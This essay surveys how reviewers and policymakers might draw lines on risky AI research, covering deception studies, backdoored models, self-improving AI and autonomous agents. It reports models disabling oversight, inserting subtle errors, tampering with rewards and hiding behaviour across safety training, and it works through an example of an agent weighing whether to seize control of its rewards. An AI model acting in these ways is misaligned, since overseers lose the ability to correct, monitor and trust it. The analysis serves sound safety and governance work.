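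A larger gap is deception that nobody plans. Meta's Cicero is an AI that plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. Its designers wanted it to be largely honest and trained its dialogue on truthful messages. But Cicero discarded any draft message that would have revealed a hostile plan, so the messages it sent could still mislead other players. In 40 games against 82 people, no message suggested that anyone had realised it was an AI. Starace and colleagues place Cicero at level 2, but concede that a review in advance would not have flagged it, since the designers neither wanted nor expected deception.

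Meinke and colleagues found leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disabling oversight mechanisms and slipping subtle errors into their work, although nobody had trained them to deceive. A reviewer who asks whether a project sets out to build a deceptive system would not have flagged any of the projects that produced those models.

### Is it gain-of-function research?

Starace and colleagues argue for controlled study over prohibition partly because deception can arise unplanned. They also cite Thilo Hagendorff, who found that advanced language models could understand and induce false beliefs while earlier, weaker models could not, which suggests the ability comes with general intelligence. They add that watching a model deceive does not reveal which part of its training caused the behaviour or what would stop it. To find out, researchers have to build deceptive models and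 try to break them, much as virologists grow viruses to develop vaccines.

The comparison with viruses also supports the opposite view. In gain-of-function research, biologists give a virus an ability it lacked, such as infecting a new species, to learn how to defend against it. Critics object that the experiment creates the danger it is supposed to prevent. The forum post *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* asks whether some AI safety work deserves the same suspicion. It applies the term to abilities that "no sane person wants" an AI to have, such as knowing whether it is being tested or in real use. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to do something close to this, switching behaviour on a cue that stood for real use.

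The post asks about precautions, such as restricting these experiments to very simple simulated worlds, but does not conclude that the experiments should stop. A ban on building the components of a dangerous model would prevent researchers from checking whether a detector would recognise one. The post also points out that code researchers put online may end up in the training data of later models, a risk that viruses do not pose.

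The comparison with gain-of-function research fits some parts of a project better than others. An escaped virus spreads without help, while a leaked backdoored model usually does nothing until somebody runs it, though this may not be true of a capable agent with internet access. A published method is more like the virus, because anyone with a model to train can repeat it and nobody can withdraw it. The comparison is therefore a better argument for reviewing publication than for forbidding an experiment on an isolated machine.

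Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, borrow biology's official criteria. An American advisory board listed seven effects that make an experiment "dual-use research of concern", meaning research whose results others could readily misuse to cause serious harm. The effects include making a germ more harmful, making it resistant to treatment or better at evading detection, and changing which hosts it can infect. Grinbaum and Adomaitis rewrite all seven for language models. They replace resistance and evasion with models' tendency to behave in unpredictable or undetectable ways. They replace the range of hosts with the low cost of building and running a model, which lets more people misuse one. They conclude that research on generative AI, including language models, can count as dual-use research of concern.

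This conclusion is too broad to help a reviewer. Most experiments do not meet the biological criteria, which are about what one experiment does to one germ, but nearly every project in the field meets the rewritten versions because they describe language models in general. Criteria closer to the biological ones would work better. If a reviewer asked whether an experiment could make harmful behaviour resist treatment or escape detection, the backdoor study would qualify on both counts and a better translation system on neither.

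Grinbaum and Adomaitis do not want to prohibit the research, and they think the label would be valuable mostly as a political signal that language models affect all of society. They acknowledge that it would have little influence on developers who do not depend on public money. They also note that one established analysis lists 21 types of harm from language models, while the benefits are hard to quantify.

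### Weighing safety against capability

Harm scores don't count benefits. Deception Research Levels assigns the same level to two projects with equally dangerous methods, even if one could make every AI system easier to control and the other has no benefit. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, try to account for benefits.

Existential risks are those that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. Each risk can be broken down as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, where the multiplication signs only mean that the factors interact. A chemical company can reduce the risk from a leak by using milder chemicals, building far from towns or giving workers protective clothing. In AI, alignment research reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces people's exposure to it, and robustness research makes systems less vulnerable.

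A project can reduce one of these factors and still leave the world no safer, because it may also make AI more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this side effect a capabilities externality. They do not regard capability as bad in itself, because a more intelligent model avoids more accidents. But such a model can do more damage if it has harmful goals or a malicious user. A project that improves safety without affecting capability is therefore a clearer gain than one that improves both.

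They recommend that researchers measure how much their method improves a safety goal, and then how much it improves general ability, for example accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Their example is anomaly detection, in which a system notices inputs unlike anything in its training. More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at this, so a researcher who simply builds a more accurate classifier will report a safety gain, although the model is no safer than ordinary progress would have made it. Other methods improve detection while hardly changing accuracy, and those pass the test.

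Hendrycks and Mazeika loosely describe the aim as a better "safety-capabilities ratio". A reviewer who took this literally could favor a project that does much less for safety. Suppose one project raises a safety score by 10 points and a capability score by 5, and another raises them by 1 and 0.1. The ratios are 2 and 10, so the second project ranks higher despite providing a tenth of the safety gain. The two scores are also in different units, and nobody has established how many points of robustness make up for one point of general ability. Hendrycks and Mazeika's more cautious advice is to avoid capability externalities altogether, which requires no conversion between the scores but would exclude the project with the larger safety gain.

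They also consider the objection that researchers must advance capabilities to study some long-term safety problems. They reply that plenty of neglected problems don't require this, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to build more capable systems. This is sensible advice for someone choosing a research topic, but it makes less sense as a rule for everyone, because if everyone waited, nobody would build those systems.

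Weighing and scoring can lead to opposite conclusions about the same project. A more efficient optimiser involves no deception, so it falls outside Deception Research Levels, but it is almost pure capability gain. The backdoor study adds practically nothing to general ability, since training a model to write insecure code on cue does not make it more capable. Its safety gain is real but does not appear in the first measurement, because Hubinger and colleagues showed that existing methods were worse than people had hoped and did not improve any safety score. Hendrycks and Mazeika value research that finds new hazards or dead ends, and they warn against requiring every project to show a direct link to a particular failure. But they do not quantify that kind of benefit, so the reviewer has to judge it.

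### The case of human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings, is a difficult case for weighing a project's possible benefits against its risks. Safety researchers helped develop it to make AI do what people want. It also made language models much more useful, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT.

For a reviewer assessing a proposal to develop training from human feedback in 2020, the best available guide might have been *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, in which Critch and Krueger (2020) considered the possible side effects of 29 research directions. One of these was preference learning, the wider field that includes learning from human feedback. Critch and Krueger warned that a system with detailed knowledge of people's preferences could manipulate them by satisfying their short-term wishes to gain their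 trust, then exploiting it later. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) raised a different concern. They argued that because users prefer smarter models, training a model to satisfy users' preferences across many tasks can amount to making it more intelligent. They suggested teaching models about lasting human values instead, such as friendship and knowledge.

Even with both warnings, the reviewer would have had to choose a measure of capability. The method might seem nearly harmless on an exam-style test of knowledge, because a model acquires most of its knowledge earlier in training. The gain is large when measured by how often people prefer the model's answers, since the method trains for this. Neither measure includes the money that a popular product attracts, which pays for the next, more capable model.

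Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely tests of human preference follow general ability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary ability tests and put them on a common scale in a table, B. They then used principal component analysis to find PC₁, the direction along which the models differ most. Model *i*'s ability score is (B · PC₁)ᵢ, which captures about 71 percent of the variation between chat models. Finally, they ranked the models by ability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means the order is identical, and they treat anything under 40 percent as low.

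Scores on MT-Bench, which uses an AI judge to approximate human preferences, had a 78.7 percent correlation with general ability. The correlation was 62.1 percent for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. Some of the best base models, which had not had the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot, did better on MT-Bench than many chat models.

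The figures from Ren and colleagues show that a high score for pleasing people is poor evidence of a safety gain. They do not show how much capability feedback training adds, because the study compared different models rather than the same model before and after training. Human feedback was also one of the three methods that failed to remove the hidden behaviour in the backdoor study, which is another reason for caution.

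With hindsight, a reviewer who insisted on minimal capability externalities would probably have flagged the method. It is much less clear that blocking the method would have made anyone safer, because companies wanted helpful chatbots and would probably have found another way to build them, perhaps one that did less to teach models to refuse harmful requests.

### Newer evidence on the two measurements

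Research from 2026 suggests that safety and capability are easier to separate than the preference benchmarks imply. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, finds that models of similar ability from different organisations differ in safety. Ability barely predicted how well models resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusals. The correlation was 0.08 across 21 models, but it is limited evidence because half of the models with jailbreak scores refused every request. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of the ways agents fail, reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability by substantially more than greater capability alone would predict. Some projects therefore seem to improve safety without adding much capability, as Hendrycks and Mazeika assumed.

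Measuring the safety gain is harder. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks. Two tests of the same capability tend to rank models in a similar order, but two tests of the same safety concept often do not. A concept such as honesty may have several independent parts, so the disagreement need not mean that the safety tests are bad. But a project could show a large gain on one test and none on another with the same label, and applicants would naturally report the first to reviewers.

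All of these measurements also need a finished model, so a reviewer with only a proposal would have to predict them. Ren and colleagues found it hard to tell in advance which safety benchmarks would be independent of general ability. They set out the usual arguments for and against working on several areas of safety research, and found that these arguments did not reliably predict what the data showed.

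People still make such predictions informally. *Expert Survey* (2025) covers research priorities in AI reliability and security. One respondent worried that research on forecasting when new AI capabilities will emerge could enable advances in dual-use capabilities, which might cancel out the research's safety benefit.

### Changing the order of discoveries

A funder can also use predictions like these without approving or refusing anything. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) proposes influencing the order in which technologies arrive, generally by delaying those that increase a risk and speeding up those that reduce it. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Governments have already done something similar for the climate by promoting low-emission energy. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the approach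 but keeps the argument.

*Differential Technology Development*, co-authored by Sandberg, describes three kinds of technology worth speeding up. Safety technologies modify the risky technology, defensive technologies protect against it without changing it, and substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk. Cryptographers, for instance, are developing new encryption before quantum computers can break the old kind. Sandberg thinks it is clear that methods of making powerful AI safe should exist before powerful AI does. Starace and colleagues' duty to develop detection alongside deception applies the same idea within a single project.

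The approach only works if someone can foresee a technology's effects and influence its timing, and Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are "sometimes viable". According to Sandberg, foresight works best when the danger lies in a technology's defining feature, when progress is gradual, or when the technology spreads slowly. Physicists could tell that a nuclear bomb would be far more destructive than ordinary explosives before anyone had built one. But Soviet military censors saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, so they let him publish it in the 1960s. American engineers translated it and used it to develop a stealth bomber.

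The backdoor study was easy to judge by Sandberg's criteria because its defining feature was a behaviour meant to survive safety training. Human feedback was harder to judge because it improves almost anything a language model does, and Sandberg warns that the effects of general-purpose technologies are unpredictable and often mixed. Human feedback is a safety technology when it teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it may increase risk when it helps to finance a more capable model, and a funder cannot speed up one effect while delaying the other.

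Sandberg would still put more effort into speeding up safety work than into blocking risky work, partly because funders' mistakes matter less there. Blocking a risky project requires every possible funder to refuse it, and the more funders there are, the more likely one is to misjudge it. A good safety project needs only one funder to recognise its value. But that funder also pays for any capability gain the project brings, as the early backers of human feedback did.

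## Where would a line on self-improving AI be drawn?

If an AI system invents a more efficient optimiser, the next model may be better at inventing, so the next improvement could come sooner. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965, and it remained theoretical for half a century. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, writes that AI companies are now starting to pursue it.

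A line on recursive self-improvement (RSI) would have to take account of who does the research, because the same optimiser could come from a student with a coding assistant or from a thousand unmonitored agents. Neither a list of topics nor a score for possible harm makes that distinction.

### What AI did at each step

Developers improve a model in roughly five steps. They have an idea, write the code, run experiments, evaluate the results and choose what goes into the next model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives figures for how much of this work the company's Claude models were doing by spring 2026.

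| Step | What Claude did | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Proposed every hypothesis in one safety project | Chose the problem |
| Code | Wrote over 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase | Directed and reviewed the work |
| Experiment | Made a small training program about 52 times faster | Set the goal and the measure of success |
| Evaluation | Checked all proposed code changes for defects | Decided which results to trust |
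| Choice of next model | No figure given | Set the direction |

The share of code was in the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, calculated from this figure that if the code is as good as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

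The experiment figure comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run faster while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, the average speed-up was about threefold. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was, so the result doesn't imply that real training runs would become 52 times faster.

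In the safety project, agents investigated whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computation. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

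Anthropic also tested Claude's judgment about what to try next. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and had another copy of Claude, which knew how the session ended, compare Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best Claude model's suggestion was better 64 percent of the time. In a second set of 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, Claude's suggestion was better only about 20 percent of the time. The first figure is therefore mostly useful for comparing models, and Anthropic presents it that way.

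Less is publicly known about other companies. In *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, Scribner (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who says the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments that people direct.

### How much faster is research going?

The speed of a single step is a poor guide to the speed of the whole process. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure the combined effect. METR's team spent eleven weeks interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on models, staffing and computing power. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The team tentatively guessed that AI assistance caused about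 80 percent of the current acceleration.

METR's published estimate of the acceleration relies on an index of benchmark scores. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. METR also had better evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what the team found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

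A faster pace can also have other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR thinks AI assistance probably mattered less than other factors in late 2025.

If AI really has doubled the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

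1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute three.
2. Researchers need computers to test their ideas. In a simple economic model where labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress is proportional to √(labour × computing power). If computing power stays the same, tripling progress takes nine times the labour.
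3. The easiest ideas go first, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour over time.

Cotra uses a range of two to three in the first step to allow for uncertainty. This gives four to nine times the labour in the second step and a final estimate of about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. But the answer is very sensitive to the starting figure. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4, the same arithmetic gives 2 × 1.4 − 1 = 1.8 for algorithms and 1.8² ≈ 3.2 for labour, before the third step.

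Staff reports only weakly support the higher figure. Participants in a METR (2026) survey estimated that AI tools had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times. METR employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier research in which people had overestimated such gains.

### A line at twice the speed

Anthropic already has a line based on the rate of progress. As Cotra describes it, the company's July 2026 safety policy defines dramatic acceleration by two conditions. Overall progress must be, or be about to be, twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than more computing power or other inputs, is the cause.

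Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already crossed this line. Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its public risk report in August, it had described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it called a true figure above two plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

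The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with a range of 1.1 to 2.9. A numerical threshold is less precise than it looks here, because the company that has to obey it also produces most of the measurements and decides which of them the public sees. An outside reviewer with full access would help, as METR's work did, but would still have to choose between 1.4 and 1.9.

A larger problem is that a rate threshold can't flag research in advance. No single project doubles a company's pace, so a reviewer with one proposal could never say that it crosses the line. The acceleration also becomes measurable only after it has been going on for some time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. A rate threshold is still useful for warning a company, once the acceleration is under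 way, that its safeguards are out of date.

### Human approval

A line based on human involvement would be easier to apply to a proposal. In 2024 an international group of scientists, including Turing Award winners, suggested that no AI system should be able to improve itself or other systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) cite this red line in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* but point out that nobody has settled what would count as meaningful approval.

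Read literally, the rule would stop some harmless work. Conitzer asked an ordinary commercial AI system to train as large a language model as it could, without telling it how. The system trained a small model from scratch, and when Conitzer asked for improvements, it tried several, apparently with some success. A person approved all this but did not help, so the experiment arguably breaks the rule, even though the resulting model was far weaker than the system that made it.

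The rule could also let dangerous work through. Suppose a company's agents plan and run everything, and a manager approves each stage based on a summary the agents wrote. Conitzer compares this to a judge deciding on bail after software has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program on a familiar question, engineers will find it even harder to overrule a system with more knowledge than they have about a new one. Time pressure would make this worse, and Anthropic reports that human review of code is already a bottleneck.

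### Thresholds for automated research

After a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries, Clymer and colleagues proposed two thresholds meant to be more exact. AI agents reach the first when they automate most of a laboratory's internal research and engineering, that is, when the laboratory would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers.

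This test can be expressed as a number. If output is proportional to staff, laying off half the staff would halve output. Giving up agents that double everyone's output would also halve it. So a laboratory passes the threshold when its agents more than double its output, or somewhat earlier if the half it laid off were the less productive half. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research employees how much they produced with its newest model compared with what they would produce without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. If it was still above two, the company had probably passed the first threshold by then, while people still chose every research direction.

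The second threshold concerns what AI could do outside a well-staffed laboratory. It has four parts:

- Agents can improve quickly, for example within a year.
- They reach capabilities sufficient to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.
- They need less than 100 times the computation that leading developers use for training.
- They need no more help than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills could give.

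Clymer and colleagues say this may never happen. A reviewer could not confirm most of it without letting the process run, so in practice they would have to forecast whether the second threshold will be crossed.

Clymer and colleagues call the two thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", so crossing either would not stop anything. They want certain safeguards in place by the time each one is reached. For the first, developers should thoroughly understand how they train and test their systems, and be able to detect agents that misuse computing power, for instance by starting an unauthorised training run. For the second, developers should quickly tell their governments about any catastrophic risk that emerges from AI-accelerated research, and protect their software from theft by people or by the AI systems themselves. Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most such measures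 take more than two years to prepare.

### Closing the loop

The strictest definition of RSI, which Anthropic uses, requires an AI system to be able to design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic says this has not happened yet. A rule based on this definition would have allowed every step in the table, and a company could avoid the rule indefinitely by leaving one small task to a person.

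It would probably also take effect too late. METR (2026) criticised an earlier risk report by Anthropic for missing the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before AI had fully automated it. METR later estimated that roughly this had happened at Anthropic that year.

Another possible line is a system's ability to modify itself. The Institute for Security and Technology, a security policy nonprofit, has a project to find "actionable risk thresholds" and plan responses to systems that can change their own behaviour. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports wide agreement that recursive self-improvement needs a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what kind. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* considers how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

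Self-modification alone would be a poor test. It would include a chatbot that saves notes about a user, since the notes change its later behaviour, and a model that trains on mathematical exercises it has written. It would also miss an agent that designs a separate successor without modifying itself.

| Where the line is | What it would allow | What it would flag or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval and assistance | Automated research that people help with and sign off | Unaided improvement, including Conitzer's small model |
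| Twice the earlier rate of progress | Any single project | A whole company, after it has accelerated |
| Clymer and colleagues' two thresholds | All research | Nothing by themselves, but they set deadlines for safeguards |
| One system closes the whole loop | Everything Anthropic reported in spring 2026 | A system that builds its successor without people |
| Ability to modify itself | An agent that designs a separate successor | Many ordinary systems that learn from their own output |

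A line that looks more workable than any of these would flag research in which AI writes the code, runs the experiments, evaluates the new model and decides whether to build on it. People who evaluate the results themselves have a chance to notice that something has gone wrong, and they lose it if AI does all four steps. Clymer and colleagues warn that agents with goals of their own could falsify safety experiments, and they advise developers not to rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it. A reviewer could check a plan against this line by finding out who decides that the next training run may start and what evidence that person sees. The rule would not slow research much, so it would not satisfy anyone whose main worry is speed.

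Anthropic is testing a delay that applies to every new frontier model, so nobody has to decide which projects count as RSI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company will, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research. Work can continue with older models. The trial could show how much a company gives up by keeping its best model out of this research for two weeks, and whether its staff find problems in that time that they would otherwise have missed.

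### Doubts about the loop

Some critics think all these lines guard against something that may not happen. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in the term refers to, since today's agents are many copies of one trained model working on separate tasks. Recent progress has come largely from training on problems whose answers software can check, such as mathematics and code. Salvaggio accepts that models have become better at these, but this does not show that they have become better at the other things research requires. A system that learns only from its own output may also end up repeating itself.

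Salvaggio's best evidence is an experiment in which agents received the research questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, but not the papers themselves. The human researchers then graded the agents' work. The agents handled the engineering but were bad at choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question, and recognising that an approach had failed.

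This is compatible with Anthropic's results, despite appearances, because the tasks differed. In the project on weak supervisors, people gave the agents a numerical score to raise, and the agents easily beat the researchers. The NeurIPS agents had to work out for themselves what would count as success. METR's estimate, like Anthropic's project, concerns well-defined tasks, so it cannot show that work without a predefined goal is speeding up.

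Anthropic argues that AI research needs few major new ideas. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress between them comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. People may therefore be able to focus on the small share of work that sets the direction while AI does the rest.

Even then, the human share limits the acceleration. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI does a fraction *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). If people keep 5 percent of the work and AI does the rest ten times faster, research goes about seven times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, research would go only twenty times faster. Research therefore can't accelerate without limit as long as people keep their 5 percent, but a factor of seven would still leave regulators very little time.

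Computing power is another limit. Anthropic mentions chip production and electricity as possible constraints. In Cotra's simple model, a hundred times more research labour produces only ten times faster algorithmic progress if the supply of computers for experiments is fixed. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how good the reasons for that finding are.

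Even people who fear RSI disagree about what it is. At an event in October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group that had to list the conditions under which starting RSI would make sense. The entries ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer concluded that the members were imagining different outcomes. Some thought of RSI as today's AI with much greater skill at hacking and mathematics, while others pictured AI running factories of robots or thinking in concepts that people could not follow. Salvaggio sees the vagueness of the idea as a reason for doubt, while Conitzer sees it as a reason to wait, because nobody can call a process safe without knowing what it would do.

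### Calls to limit RSI

Political demands have come before any agreement on the definition. Heads of state issued a joint statement called *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, and the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, responded on 28 September 2026. In *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), the institute's policy director welcomes the leaders' recognition that companies cannot manage the risks alone, and their call for an international governance institution.

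Brakel wants more than this. Citing the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, he says countries should press companies to "immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement" until research has made it safe. He also asks for binding independent oversight and for investment in hardware that could verify an agreement between the United States and China. He opposes any deal that would shield the companies from liability.

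The demand is to "limit" the use of AI in research, which is weaker than a ban. Its effect would depend on how recursive self-improvement is defined. If any AI contribution to AI development counts, the limit would affect most of the code Anthropic writes. If only a closed loop counts, companies could agree to it today without changing anything. The institute seems aware that the definition needs work, since it also supports the Institute for Security and Technology's project on thresholds.

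Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It adds that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. It believes a pause by one company alone would mainly change who is in the lead.

### When a rival faces the same choice

Whether that reasoning is sound depends on how large the risk is. Conitzer analyses it as a game in which two players, who could be companies or countries, each decide whether to begin RSI. A player who begins gains a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage *r*, which both players suffer equally. The table gives one player's payoff in four versions of the game.

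| Risk *r* | Do the two risks add up? | Both begin | Only this player begins | Only the rival begins | Neither begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Yes | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 3/4 | Yes | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
| 3/2 | Yes | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |
| 3/2 | No | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |

When the two players' risks add together, starting RSI changes a player's payoff by 1 − *r*, whatever the rival does, so a selfish player starts if *r* is below 1. If both start, each ends up with 1 − 2*r*, so both gain when *r* is below 1/2. When *r* is between 1/2 and 1, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by starting but both would prefer that neither had. When *r* is above 1, starting hurts a player even if the rival doesn't start, so the sensible choice is to hold back.

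The last row assumes that the risks do not add up, perhaps because either every RSI process ends in disaster or none does. A second process then makes no difference. Conitzer illustrates this with two neighbours who like candles and live in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if living there alone, but if one is going to light candles anyway, the other might as well do the same, because this won't change whether the house burns. Both lighting candles is then a stable outcome, and so is neither lighting any. Conitzer suggests that people could drift into the bad outcome out of habit, if they had always burned tiny candles and the shop suddenly sold only huge ones.

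The two high-stakes versions call for different agreements. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a company that secretly breaks a pause gains 1/4 instead of 0, so a pause needs inspections and penalties. In the flammable house, a company loses 1/2 by breaking the pause, even if nobody finds out, so it only needs to be confident that its rival will hold back too. Anthropic writes that the incentive to cheat on a pause would be enormous, because whoever carried on could inherit the lead. That is true if *r* is below 1. Someone who believes the extinction warnings should put *r* far above 1, and would then see little reason to cheat.

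A clear line would help in either case. Conitzer admits that real companies have no single button to press, but notes that people could create a definite decision point by defining a red line. Without one, each company can tell itself that its latest step was ordinary development.

The model leaves out a good deal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which uses a similar game to study whether self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, lists some of the same simplifications in its own model. There are only two players, and each makes one yes-or-no choice. In reality the players can watch each other and change course, which should make restraint easier, but there are more than two of them, which makes it harder. They may also disagree about *r*. A third company that expects RSI to produce only better chatbots might put *r* at 1/4 and so begin. If the companies'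 risks do not add together, the other two would then do better to begin as well, even if both put *r* at 3/2.

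## Where would a line on autonomous agents be drawn?

An agent that can carry out a long plan without supervision might run a fraud, break into a network or stop people from switching it off. A line on self-improving AI would cover none of these, so several groups have proposed lines on autonomy itself, though they disagree about what makes an autonomous agent dangerous.

### Agents that plan far ahead

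Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". They worry most about agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than people and that learn by reinforcement learning, which favours actions that bring a reward. If such an agent aims to maximise its reward and people can withhold that reward, it has a strong incentive to remove human control when it gets the opportunity. Cohen and colleagues argue that long-term planning agents in general have this incentive, not only those trained by reinforcement learning.

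An invented example shows why it matters how far ahead an agent plans. An agent earns one unit of reward a day, but its supervisors withhold the reward on one day in ten. Seizing control of the rewards would take 30 days, during which the agent would earn nothing, and after a failed attempt it would never earn anything again. If the agent plans 100 days ahead, it expects 90 units from cooperating and at most 70 from seizing control, so it cooperates. If it plans 1,000 days ahead, it expects 900 units from cooperating and 970 from a successful seizure, so it makes the attempt if its chance of success is above 900/970, or about 93 percent.

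The same agent would behave well in a sealed test environment, where its chance of success is close to zero. Testers could only learn what it would do with a real opportunity by giving it one. Cohen and colleagues conclude that tests are unlikely to uncover the danger in a sufficiently capable agent, so they want to stop developers from building one.

Cohen and colleagues would identify dangerous projects by the developer's resources when regulators can't rely on tests. Governments would strictly restrict the resources needed to build such an agent, through mandatory reporting and controls on production. A regulator could then act once a developer had the means to build one, before any agent misbehaved. Someone would still have to estimate how many resources a dangerous project needs. A low estimate would catch harmless projects, and better training methods would keep reducing that amount,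 as they would with MIRI's limits on computation.

Part of this test is unusually easy to apply to a proposal, because a training plan normally describes what the agent will earn rewards for and over how long. The reviewer can't tell from the plan how capable the agent will become, so the resource figure has to serve as a proxy for capability. The argument also assumes that a trained agent will pursue reward, which is uncertain. Denison and colleagues' reward-tampering experiment gives this assumption some support, since some of the models rewrote the code that calculated their rewards, but editing a file is very different from planning for months to escape human control.

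### How much control people give up

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sorts agents by how much of a program the AI model controls. Its four authors all worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

| What the model does | Name of the level | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Produces output that does not affect what the program does next | Simple processor | Everything |
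| Chooses between paths that a programmer has written | Router | How each path works |
| Chooses a tool and the inputs to give it | Tool call | What the program's functions do |
| Decides what to do next and whether to continue | Multi-step agent | Which functions exist |
| Writes new code and runs it | Fully autonomous agent | Nothing |

They considered how each level would affect 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, drawing on research and on companies' descriptions of their products. Some benefits grow with autonomy, because a more independent agent can take over more of a task, but so do risks to privacy, safety and security. At the first four levels, developers control the code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code can create security breaches its developers did not foresee.

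Mitchell and colleagues conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms, and that developers should keep agents partly under human control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people found the error by comparing several warning systems.

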